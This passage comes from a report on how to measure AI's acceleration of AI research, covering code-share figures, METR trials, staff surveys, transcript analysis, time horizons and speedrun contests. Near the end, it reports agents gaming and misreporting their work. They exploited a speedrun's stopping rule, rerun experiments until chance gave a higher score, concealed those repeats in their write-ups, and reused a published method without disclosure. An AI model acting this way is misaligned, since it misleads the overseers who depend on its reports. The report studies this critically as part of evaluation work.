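| 2.5-fold (Rush's example) | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 |

Some evidence on quality favours Kwa. Many Anthropic employees believe that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 but had roughly caught up by May 2026, though not all agree. Some of the additional code is clearly useful. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic would probably never have assigned an engineer to it for that long, so the fixes were worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's normal work.

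An uplift above 2 from coding alone is therefore plausible, but counting code cannot establish it. Anthropic could narrow the range with little effort. It could take samples of code written by people and by AI, remove every line the programs do not need, and compare how much remains. It could also publish how its researchers divided their time before and after they had agents.

### Following the extra code past the merge

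Assessors can also check what happens to the extra code after developers merge it. For example, each developer at a firm might merge three times as many changes as before, while the share that developers later reverse stays the same.

This would be good evidence that the additional code is not broken. It would be weaker evidence that the code is valuable, because no one has a reason to reverse a working feature just because nobody needs it. If managers had ordered the increase, developers could also have achieved part of it by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

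Comparing code with finished products is a stricter test. Suppose a software firm's code output quadruples but it releases only 40% more software. Kwa's formula fits those figures only if the exponent is about 0.24 instead of 0.5. With that exponent, an eightfold rise in code would give an uplift of about 1.7.

An AI laboratory would need to count finished research, such as experiments whose results changed a later decision, rather than software releases. Releasing software is not its purpose, and a researcher may learn something important from code that never becomes a product.

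### Why the share stops being informative

Suppose people keep writing the same amount of code while agents add more and more. AI's share is 80% when the total reaches five times its original level, 90% at ten times, and 99% at 100 times. Going from 10 to 100 times the code could transform a research team, but it raises AI's share by only nine percentage points, which a small error in attributing code to people or AI could hide.

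Once people stop writing code, the share stays at 100%. Cherny's share could not rise after January 2026, even if later models could do ten times as much with half the guidance. The share is also the same whether an engineer specifies every function or sets a goal on Monday and reads the result on Friday. The limit of 1/(1 − f) keeps rising as automation approaches 100%, but f is a share of working time, which the share of code does not measure.

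Google has reached a similar conclusion. Fraga (2026), in *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz*, reports Pichai's view that the percentage of code written by AI is no longer relevant and that the company now follows productivity and quality. 龙, in *谷歌CEO最新访谈*, a Chinese account of a Pichai interview, gives two such figures for the four weeks after the launch of Gemini 4 Argon, Google's flagship model. Code volume rose by 30% (the Chinese text has "code sales", apparently an error), and the rate at which engineers undid changes fell by about a third. Together these imply about 13% fewer reversals in total. Some faults take longer than four weeks to appear, though.

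### What to count instead

Measuring how much direction the AI needs is more informative, and companies can do this using transcripts of their agents' work. Anthropic has analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from 235,000 people, classifying the kind of work, who was doing it and whether it succeeded. A company could apply the same method to its own research.

One such measure is the number of human interventions per experiment, counting corrections, changes of direction and takeovers. If this falls from three to 0.3, each researcher can supervise many more experiments, even if the share of code written by AI stays at 100%. At Anthropic, the rate of interventions in coding sessions fell steadily for a year, including on the hardest tasks. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude clearly succeeded without correction in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier. Another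 Claude model judged whether each session succeeded.

Interventions can also fall because people stop checking. The logs look the same whether an overworked researcher accepts everything or the agent makes no mistakes. Interventions can even rise as agents improve, because researchers give harder tasks to agents they trust, and those tasks need more help. An assessor should compare tasks of similar difficulty and have experts examine a random sample of uncorrected work.

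A second measure is how long agents work unattended. Clock time alone is misleading, because an agent stuck in a loop can run all night, and a faster model finishes the same task sooner. A better measure counts only work that a researcher later uses, and expresses its length as the time a person would have needed. Unlike the time horizon, which comes from tests, this shows what companies trust agents to do.

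Anthropic tracked the share of R&D work that AI completed with only high-level supervision, which comes close to combining these two measures. That share rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026, when AI's share of code was already too high to rise much further. The significance of the 26% figure depends on what Anthropic counts as high-level supervision.

Finally, the count should record who chose the research question. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents investigated whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In 800 hours of combined work, the agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best achievable result, while two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. The method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. AI's share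 of this project was 100% if measured by experiments designed but zero if measured by questions chosen, because people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules.

Real projects will often fall between these extremes. For example, an agent may suggest ten experiments and a researcher may approve two. A useful log would record who proposed each experiment, who approved it, and whether the researcher changed it first. If researchers begin to approve nearly everything without changes, either the agents' judgement has become very good or human approval has become a formality. A company could test which is true by mixing in proposals that experts know to be poor and checking whether researchers reject them.

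## Measuring how much faster researchers work with AI

Labour uplift depends on how what researchers achieve with AI compares with what they would have achieved without it. A log of merged code cannot show the latter, but assessors have three ways to estimate it. In a randomised trial, people do some of their tasks without AI. In a survey, they estimate what they would have achieved without it. In transcript analysis, an AI model reads records of their sessions with a coding agent and estimates how long the work would have taken without AI.

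### Randomised trials

METR ran the best-known trial between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI, and compared how long the two sets of tasks took. Random assignment makes the two sets about equally hard, so a large difference in average time should come from the AI.

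The developers took 19% longer with AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Joel Becker of METR discusses this mismatch in an episode of the Complex Systems podcast, *The great developer speed-up, with Joel Becker of METR*.

The measured slowdown is now out of date. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, on code they knew extremely well, and the confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. The gap between how fast they believed they worked and how fast they actually worked still matters, because METR knows of no other study that measured both in the same people. Much of the case for distrusting researchers' estimates of their own speed therefore rests on 16 developers using old models.

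### When developers refuse to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, covering more than 800 tasks and 57 developers. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reported that the results were unreliable. With AI, the ten developers who had also been in the first trial took 18% less time and the 47 newcomers took 4% less, which makes them about 1.2 and 1.04 times as fast. Both confidence intervals included zero.

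The design had stopped working because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to join because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Of the developers METR surveyed, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

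For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts five of them to nine hours each and the other five to one hour each. This halves the total time, from 100 hours to 50. But if the developer submits only the first five tasks, the trial shows a saving of 10%.

| What developers did | Effect on the measured speed-up |
|---|---|
| Enthusiastic AI users declined to take part | Too low |
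| Participants withheld tasks they did not want to do by hand | Too low |
| Participants abandoned tasks after drawing "no AI" | Probably too low, if they dropped the slowest ones |
| Participants did other work while an agent ran | Too low if they counted the waiting time |
| Participants chose tasks that suit AI | Too high as a measure of value, if those tasks matter less |
| Participants produced work of different quality with AI | Could go either way |

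METR thinks the first two effects matter most and that its estimate is probably a lower bound. This bias is a problem for early warning mainly because it grows as AI improves. More people refuse and participants hold back more tasks, so the measured speed-up could stay flat while the true one rises.

Trials also become more expensive. If AI makes a task ten times as fast, about 91% of the hours the organisers pay for go to tasks done by hand. METR could pay more and run shorter, more intensive experiments. It could also assign each person to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. Nobody could then withhold individual tasks, but even more people would refuse to join, and the trial would need more participants to detect the same effect.

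METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids the refusals because every participant uses AI. METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them all eight hours of active working time to make the same model fine-tuning program run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

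This compares two models on one task with a clear numerical score. To estimate the total gain from AI, an assessor would have to link several such comparisons, going back to people working without AI, and the errors would multiply. Four comparisons that were each 20% too high would make the total about twice its true value. Still, repeating the same trial with each new model would show whether the tools are improving faster, and researchers would have little reason to refuse to take part.

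### Asking the staff

Surveys are cheaper and easy to run inside a company. Their main weakness is that respondents must estimate how much work they would have done in a month without AI.

Anthropic has published estimates of how much several models raise productivity. The Memo's *Special edition* (2026) quotes its results for Claude Opus 4.6, from a survey of 16 staff. Their estimates of the productivity gain ranged from 30% to 700% (1.3 to 8 times as productive), with a median of 100% (twice as productive) and a mean of 152%.

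A single answer can noticeably change the mean of a sample this small. If only one person gave the highest answer, removing it would lower the mean from 2.5 times to about 2.2. A post that the user wunan shared on the forum LessWrong gives a median of 2 and a mean above 3 for heavy users of the previous model, Opus 4.5. The mean was lower for the newer model, probably more because of who answered than because of what the models could do.

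The median rose to about 4 in Anthropic's March poll on the next model, Mythos Preview, and to about 12 by the autumn, though the later figure is informal.

METR's own survey, between February and April 2026, was larger and more careful. METR questioned 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, and separated the speed of their work from its value. The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed. For value, METR tried three wordings:

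- how long the respondent would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI;
- how many copies of the respondent, without AI, the team would have to hire as a replacement;
- what fraction of the value would have remained without AI.

The medians ranged from 1.4 to 2. The first and third wordings should have given nearly equivalent answers but did not, so the answers depend partly on wording.

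METR gives an example of how AI can increase speed more than it increases the value of the work. Suppose someone spends a tenth of the working week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If AI did not help with anything else, the same week's work would take 0.9 + 30 × 0.1 = 3.9 weeks without it. One minor project can therefore produce a nearly fourfold speedup.

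METR has other reasons to suspect that the answers are too high. Its own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Of the seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions, METR could inspect the finished work of two, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain. The sample was also not representative, as only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part.

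### Can a fourfold gain and a 15% gain both be true?

In February 2026 Dario Amodei estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's overall progress by only 15% to 20%. Some staff felt two or four times as productive, but they were describing their own output, whereas overall progress also depends on compute.

The table applies the formula from "From faster researchers to faster progress" to each staff figure, treating the figure as labour uplift. The "compute-heavy" column uses a labour exponent of 0.3 and the assumption that better methods produced half of earlier progress. The other column uses Redwood Research's preferred values, 0.55 and two thirds.

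| Staff figure | Speed of progress, compute-heavy | Speed of progress, Redwood Research | Estimate of overall progress at about that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (Opus 4.6) | 1.12 | 1.31 | 1.15–1.2 (Amodei, February) |
| 4 (Mythos Preview) | 1.26 | 1.76 | "Well short of" 2 (Anthropic, April) |
| 12 (informal) | 1.55 | 2.95 | About 2 (METR, November) |

Amodei's estimate is consistent with the February survey even if the survey's respondents were right. It is not consistent with the fourfold figure under either set of assumptions, but that figure came a month later and was for a stronger model. Staff may also have overstated their gains. Redwood Research's guess of 1.55 for Mythos Preview implies 18% faster progress, which is within Amodei's range.

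Two equally natural ways of correcting the fourfold figure for the error found in the 2025 trial give different results. Being four times as fast means taking 25% of the old time. In the trial, developers' estimates were too low by 39 percentage points, and adding those points gives 64% of the old time, an uplift of 1.6. The true time was also about 1.5 times what developers believed, and multiplying by that ratio instead gives 37%, an uplift of 2.7. Kwa (2026) adds that the trial's error came partly from inexperience with AI, which does not apply to Anthropic's staff.

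Anthropic wrote that it took the fourfold figure seriously. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had criticised the lack of detail about the survey, suspected that well-informed employees put labour uplift closer to 1.5 than to 4. If he had believed the uplift was really fourfold, his median forecast for AI that can automate coding would have dropped from four years away to about 1.3.

Greenblatt's doubts about the survey were reasonable, but his forecast of the pace of progress now looks too low. According to Mowshowitz, he expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Anthropic estimated a factor of at least 1.5 in September, and METR estimated about 2 in November. Discounting self-reports can therefore also lead to large errors, although these later estimates don't show that the spring poll was right, because newer models arrived in between.

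### What a better questionnaire would ask

Anthropic also used a survey to judge whether Opus 4.6 could automate research, a judgment that affected its safety precautions. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines that survey in detail. Anthropic asked 16 staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools, and used their answers as its main evidence that the risk was very low.

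The lowest probability respondents could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so the sixteen would have given the same unanimous answer whether they each saw a 40% chance or none. The wording may also have nudged them toward that answer, since the survey's title named the safety level that Anthropic was trying to rule out, and the key table had a label about capabilities "we don't expect to see".

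Five people initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic asked only those five to clarify what they had meant, then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. METR considered the follow-ups a minor problem and saw no sign of strong pressure. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR criticised Anthropic for counting the missing answer as a no. METR expected Anthropic to correct this.

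The sample was also small. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 at random and all had agreed, about one in six of its staff could plausibly have disagreed. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but relied on other evidence, such as its own tests of the model and the absence of credible reports that the model had automated any important field.

These criticisms suggest a short questionnaire:

- If you lost all AI tools but could do everything X times as fast, including thinking and meetings, what X would have made last month's work equally valuable?
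- What share of last month's AI-assisted work would you have done without AI, and how much did the rest matter?
- How likely is it, from 0% to 100%, that this model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months?
- How many hours have you used this model, and for what kinds of work?
- What do you expect your answer to the first question to be in a year?

The company should also ask managers the first question, since they see what a whole team delivers. METR recommends asking both managers and productivity specialists. Greenblatt would rather hear from employees who have thought hard about the definitions than from a representative sample. These two groups' answers could differ a lot, so a company should survey both and publish the results separately.

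In METR's survey, the median respondent reported a gain in value of 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. If METR asks the same people again next year, it can partly check their answers by comparing their forecasts with what they then report. A large mismatch would suggest that the forecasts or the later reports are wrong, though agreement would not prove either right.

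How the company runs the survey matters as much as the questions. It should use a neutral title, follow up with everyone or a random selection, and publish the exact wording, the number of blank answers and the full spread of answers. Ideally, an outside organisation would collect the answers, because staff know that a high answer could bring restrictions on their own work. METR did part of this in its autumn assessment of Anthropic. According to Lorica, it reviewed employee surveys and interviewed about 15 staff itself.

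Surveys could also attach real consequences to the answers. METR's median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, but nobody had to pay. METR suggests making the choice real by taking the tools away from some respondents. It also suggests asking employers, who receive most of the benefit.

### Estimating time from transcripts

Coding agents record everything that users type and everything the agent does, so an assessor can study ordinary work without interrupting it. In a note for METR (2026), Amy Deng tested this approach on 5,305 Claude Code sessions from seven of METR's technical staff in January 2026.

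Deng used one AI model to condense each session, keeping the changes to the code. A second model, GPT-5, identified which of the user's requests had succeeded, based on the condensed version. It then estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed to produce the same results without AI. Failed and abandoned work counted as zero, as did time spent setting up the agents.

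To measure the time users actually spent, Deng divided the day into ten-minute windows and added up those in which the user had typed something. A window counted once even if the user was directing several agents. The time savings factor is the estimated time without AI divided by the time spent. If GPT-5 estimates 12 hours without AI and the user was active in 18 windows, or three hours, the factor is 4.

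The seven people's factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13. The person with the highest factor also ran the most agents at once, averaging more than two, while the others mostly used one at a time. METR's earlier trials had people do one task after another, which may have hidden gains from running agents in parallel.

Deng treats these numbers as a soft upper bound on how much AI raised each person's productivity. People use the agent where it helps most, so the sessions leave out meetings and other work that AI barely speeds up. Someone who works four times as fast for half the day and at normal speed for the rest is 2.5 times as fast overall. People also use the agent for tasks they would never have done by hand. In eight finished pieces of one person's work that Deng checked, such tasks made up about 47% of the estimated time.

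GPT-5's use of a generic engineer as the reference also raises the figure, because METR's staff specialise in their work and would have finished faster than that engineer. GPT-5 also tended to count a task as successful when the user gave up and closed the session.

These corrections can be large. Suppose a researcher spends four hours coding with a factor of 10, which counts as an estimated 40 hours of work, and then four hours in meetings. If 47% of the coding work would not have been done without AI and had no value, 21 useful hours remain. Adding the meetings gives 25 hours of work in an eight-hour day, so the uplift is about 3 instead of 10. The bound is "soft" because AI might help more with work outside the coding agent, although Deng doubts this was true of METR's staff.

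Deng compared the model's estimates with 34 made by people and found that the two usually agreed within a factor of two or three. That is precise enough to tell a threefold gain from a hundredfold one, but not from a fourfold one.

Epoch AI adapted the method to OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent whose source code is public. Epoch had no transcripts, so it asked three AI models to estimate the effort behind each of 7,524 merged changes. Between July and September 2025, core contributors did more on 0.7% of their working days than they could have done in an estimated 24 hours without AI. That share had risen to 8.2% by the second quarter of 2026.

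The three models' estimates ranked the changes in a very similar order of effort, but for a typical change the highest estimate of hours was 2.5 times the lowest. The rise over time is therefore more reliable than the level. Even so, an upper bound can rise more than the true uplift if engineers spend more of their time on work they would previously have skipped.

A large increase in coding activity may produce a much smaller increase in finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not. Coding activity rose by 180% with autonomous agents, but software releases rose by only about 30%.

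Once the method exists, a company can easily repeat transcript analysis every month. Testing the method against a trial would make it more useful. METR could give a fixed task to some people with AI and to others without it, have GPT-5 use the first group's transcripts to estimate how long the task would have taken without AI, and compare that estimate with the second group's actual time. If the estimates were consistently 50% too high, a company could correct its monthly figures accordingly. It would still have to ask its researchers which of the tasks in their transcripts had been worth doing.

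## Testing whether AI agents can do AI research

Controlled tests can show progress earlier than the other indicators, because an assessor can test a new model as soon as its training ends, before anyone has reorganised their work around it. Surveys and transcripts only cover models that researchers already use. Controlled tests also hold constant the task, the budget and the amount of human help, which vary in everyday work.

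Recent history fits this order. In CORE-Bench, an agent gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. The online summary *AI R&D Automation* reports that the best score rose from 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. At Anthropic, the share of R&D work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose sharply later, between March and August 2026. A single example is weak evidence, and reproducing a paper is a small part of research.

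### Fixed tasks that a program can score

The cheapest tests give an agent a set task and have a program score the result. RE-Bench compares agents with human experts on seven machine-learning engineering problems under time limits. In PostTrainBench, agents have a fixed time to improve small language models through further training. According to *AI R&D Automation*, the best agents in early 2026 raised the models' scores by 25–28%, while human-tuned versions gained 51%.

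*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that automatic marking makes such tests objective, repeatable and cheap to run in large numbers. Automatic marking also limits them to tasks where a program can detect success.

Even then, the program may accept inadequate work. SWE-bench accepts a bug fix if it passes the software project's own tests. METR found that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass, for reasons such as poor code quality and ignoring the project's conventions. If that rate applied to a model that scores 80%, only about 40% of its fixes would be good enough to merge. The practical loss is probably smaller, because maintainers also reject changes written by people, and an agent can revise its work after a review. But the benchmark score leaves out the work of reviewing.

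### The time horizon

Scores on different benchmarks are hard to compare, so METR converts results into human working time. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method. Skilled people attempt a large set of tasks, mostly in software and research, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

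P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b).

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and b describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and b is 1, the agent succeeds on 80% of three-hour tasks, 50% of 12-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks.

The agent usually finishes much faster than a person would, so a 12-hour horizon does not mean that it works alone for 12 hours. Because the fitted curve has only two parameters, it becomes flatter if a new model solves more of the hardest tasks. This can lower the model's estimated 80% horizon even though the model got no worse at anything.

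Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) lists the time horizons of leading models: about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in 2024, 6 hours for GPT-5.2 in 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. For the next model, Claude Mythos Preview, METR gave only a lower bound of 16 hours, because that was near the limit of what its tasks could measure.

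The recent values are imprecise. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model had solved nearly every task and few long ones remained to show where it fails. METR (2026) also reported in January that it had measured how long humans take on only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and had estimated the rest.

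*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting people's failed attempts would raise time horizons by 28–47%. METR thinks that correcting errors in the task lengths might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, but it can't rule out a reduction anywhere from 0 to 60%. If METR's human times were systematically wrong by as much as individual people differ from each other, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 12 hours could really be 5 or 28 hours. The doubling time of horizons is much more certain. It changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis.

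However, equal multiples of the time horizon are not always equally difficult to achieve. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The rise from GPT-4's 4 minutes to o1's 40 falls mostly in the range where difficulty barely changes, so it probably overstates that year's progress compared with later tenfold rises.

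In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements, adding much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but that models are weaker at judgement than at coding.

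### Why doubling the horizon does not double automation

One of the time horizon's inventors warned in a January 2026 note for METR that doubling a model's time horizon may not reduce the time a researcher spends helping it. Suppose a researcher steps in six times during a project and spends ten minutes on each problem. A model with twice the horizon might need help only three times, but if its mistakes are subtler and each takes 20 minutes to sort out, the researcher still spends an hour.

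Some work also needs far more than a 50% chance of success. If errors are serious and hard to spot, an agent may have to succeed at least 98% of the time before it saves any effort. METR cannot measure such reliability with its current tasks. Measuring a 99% horizon would require around 300 very different tasks of each length, almost none of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test, even a perfect model would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero.

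Horizons also differ widely between kinds of work. METR found similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's scale with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on their own internal work. At 80% success, the horizons Naam extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may come from the extrapolation, which used the models' scores on a capability index. Even so, the comparison is a strong reason not to assume that a model with a 12-hour horizon can be trusted with every 12-hour job.

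To estimate labour uplift from time horizons, METR would need to know, for tasks of each length, how long people spend instructing an agent, waiting for it, and checking and fixing its output. The transcript methods in the previous section could provide some of this data.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

Most benchmark tasks have a maximum score, beyond which a better agent can't score higher. Optimisation contests leave room for improvement and come with a record of what people have achieved. The best-studied is the NanoGPT speedrun, in which contestants train a small language model (124 million parameters in the starting version) on eight H100 chips. The goal is to reach a fixed loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, as quickly as possible. Contestants can change almost anything about the training method, and every record is public, so the contest also serves as a small-scale measure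 of algorithmic progress.

Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. In April METR classified each record by how original it was and where the idea came from. Ideas imported directly from elsewhere sped up training 6.7-fold, adapted ideas 3-fold and newly invented ones 1.6-fold. These factors multiply to roughly the total speed-up. Most of the gain came from fairly obvious changes, such as moving to a faster software library. But about a third of the records since January 2025 were new inventions, and one earlier invention, a training algorithm called Muon, was later used to train large commercial models.

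AI agents share credit for four of the records, each with a human partner. One agent discovered that one of the code's settings had no effect, an error that people had missed for months. METR judged that none of the four contributions was deep, but they looked much like a random sample of recent human records, and four cases are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas. The published information also leaves out failed attempts, the computing power each agent used, and how much its human partner guided it.

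### What a 1% improvement costs

In July METR ran its own agents on the speedrun so it could count everything they spent. It used the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a human achieve the same improvement, to compare them with people. Agents tend to find easy gains quickly and then stall, while people make slower but steadier progress. Agents are therefore better value below that budget, and people are better value above it.

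METR first estimated the human cost. Two of the most successful contributors described six of their records, which took about 24 hours each on average and improved the speed by 9.8% in total. They spent most of that time on ideas that failed. METR also had an AI model estimate the effort behind other records, and settled on about 16 hours per 1% improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. This may be too low, because it leaves out much of the time contributors spent thinking and the research they borrowed from others.

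METR then gave six models up to $10,000 and five days each, starting from a record set in March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to improve on it, but the gains vanished when METR repeated the measurements, so their expenditure horizons were zero. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, finished with a gain of about 1.5%. At the rate METR used for people, $10,000 of human work would have produced a gain of about 4%.

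The result depends heavily on the human estimate:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The agents' set-up was also inefficient. They had constant access to 32 chips, and experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. METR doubts that a cheaper set-up would have changed the horizons much, because the agents were running out of useful ideas.

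The contest's maintainer considered about 70% of the ideas good enough to merge, but those ideas accounted for only 50–60% of the speed-up. Some of the other ideas exploited the way the contest decides when a run has finished, for example by ending training at the first check that happened to reach the target. The maintainer liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data but described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and said it would be less useful for other models.

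The most useful early warning would be a rapid rise in the expenditure horizon from one model to the next. Once agents stop falling behind people at large budgets, the two curves no longer cross and the horizon is undefined. METR notes that if this happened across all of frontier AI research, it would meet many definitions of automated AI R&D. But the measure only covers agents working alone, so it would miss a model that made human contestants much faster but couldn't compete by itself.

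### Why long runs give different answers

Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran much longer searches on another track of the speedrun. On this track, contestants can change only the training algorithm and its settings, and whoever needs the fewest training steps wins.

In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents made about 10,000 training runs over two weeks, using around 14,000 chip-hours. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 reached the target in 2,930 steps, ahead of the human baseline of 2,990. But the agents could read other contestants' proposals and relied heavily on them. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline. Staff also intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress but sometimes to enforce the rules or restart an agent that had stopped to ask for instructions.

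Its August follow-up, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, removed internet access and tested 18 models in 153 runs. The agents started from a method that needed 3,290 steps, while the best human submission needed 2,600. The table shows how much of that gap some of the models closed.

| Model | Gap closed after 24 hours | Gap closed by the end | Length of the best run (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
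| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 24% | 52% | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 |

A one-day test would have shown Fable 5 only slightly ahead of Opus 5, and GPT-5.6 Sol slightly ahead of Opus 4.8. Luck could explain differences that small, since two runs of the same model typically ended the first day about 54 steps apart, or 8% of the gap. Over several days, the better models widened their lead because they managed their experiments better. Almost all the models found similar ideas, but weaker ones dropped an idea after a single bad result or a crash caused by their own bug. Fable 5 and Opus 5 retried failed ideas whenever the rest of the method had changed.

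Repeated attempts also raise the score. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued the most promising one. If results follow a bell curve with the spread Prime Intellect observed, the best of three runs beats the average by about 40 steps, or 6% of the gap. The best run's score is a fair measure of what a company could achieve, because companies can also run an agent many times and keep the best result. It is misleading if readers take it for a typical run, or if the assessor gives one model more attempts than another.

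The starting point is probably the main reason Fable 5's 82% is so much higher than the 1.5% that Opus 4.8 gained in METR's test. METR began from a method that contestants had already refined for almost two years. Prime Intellect began well behind the human record, so much of what its agents found was already known to people. In a similar test by the company Intology, agents given 2.7 days and no internet access recovered less than 10% of the progress that people had made in five months.

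In its best-known test, Anthropic asks each new model it releases to speed up code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. Anthropic warns that the result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the original code leaves, and that real training runs would speed up far less. The rise from 3-fold to 52-fold on the same code is still good evidence that the models have become much better at this kind of work.

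### Open research questions

In all these contests, someone else has chosen the goal and the agent can check its score at any time. Researchers often have neither a set goal nor a score to check, so they must decide which question is worth asking and what would count as an answer.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that removed part of this help. Epoch asked two models to invent a new way to train language models after their initial training. It compared their methods with one from a recent paper that neither model had seen. In that paper's method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours, no internet access and a strong existing method to beat.

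On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method produced 35% of the human method's gain. But it also slowed training, and at equal training time, the part that followed the rules produced 15% of that gain. The 15% seems to have come from existing techniques. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both agents' write-ups made the results look better than they were. The agents had repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a higher score, even though their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5 said its repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but barely mentioned them in its report, and Sol left them out. An assessor who trusted the write-ups would have recorded two successes. A company that has to check all of an agent's work closely enough to catch this saves much less time.

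Newer models had probably seen the human paper during training. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the published method without disclosing it, but still did not fully match the original. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch gave it the paper. This suggests that the agents have trouble both thinking of a complex idea and carrying it out. The experiment covered only one human method, so the percentages might have been quite different with another paper.

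Kirgis and colleagues gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers and had it write a full paper on each. The agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model and separate money for experiments. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, graded the agent's papers as if reviewing for a major conference. They gave one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

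The agents did all the engineering without help. They also proposed research directions close to those the authors had taken, but dismissed them after testing them on tiny or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach. Their own AI reviewers kept finding serious flaws, and the agents responded by adding caveats to the paper. Both agents stopped with time left and less than half of the model budget spent.

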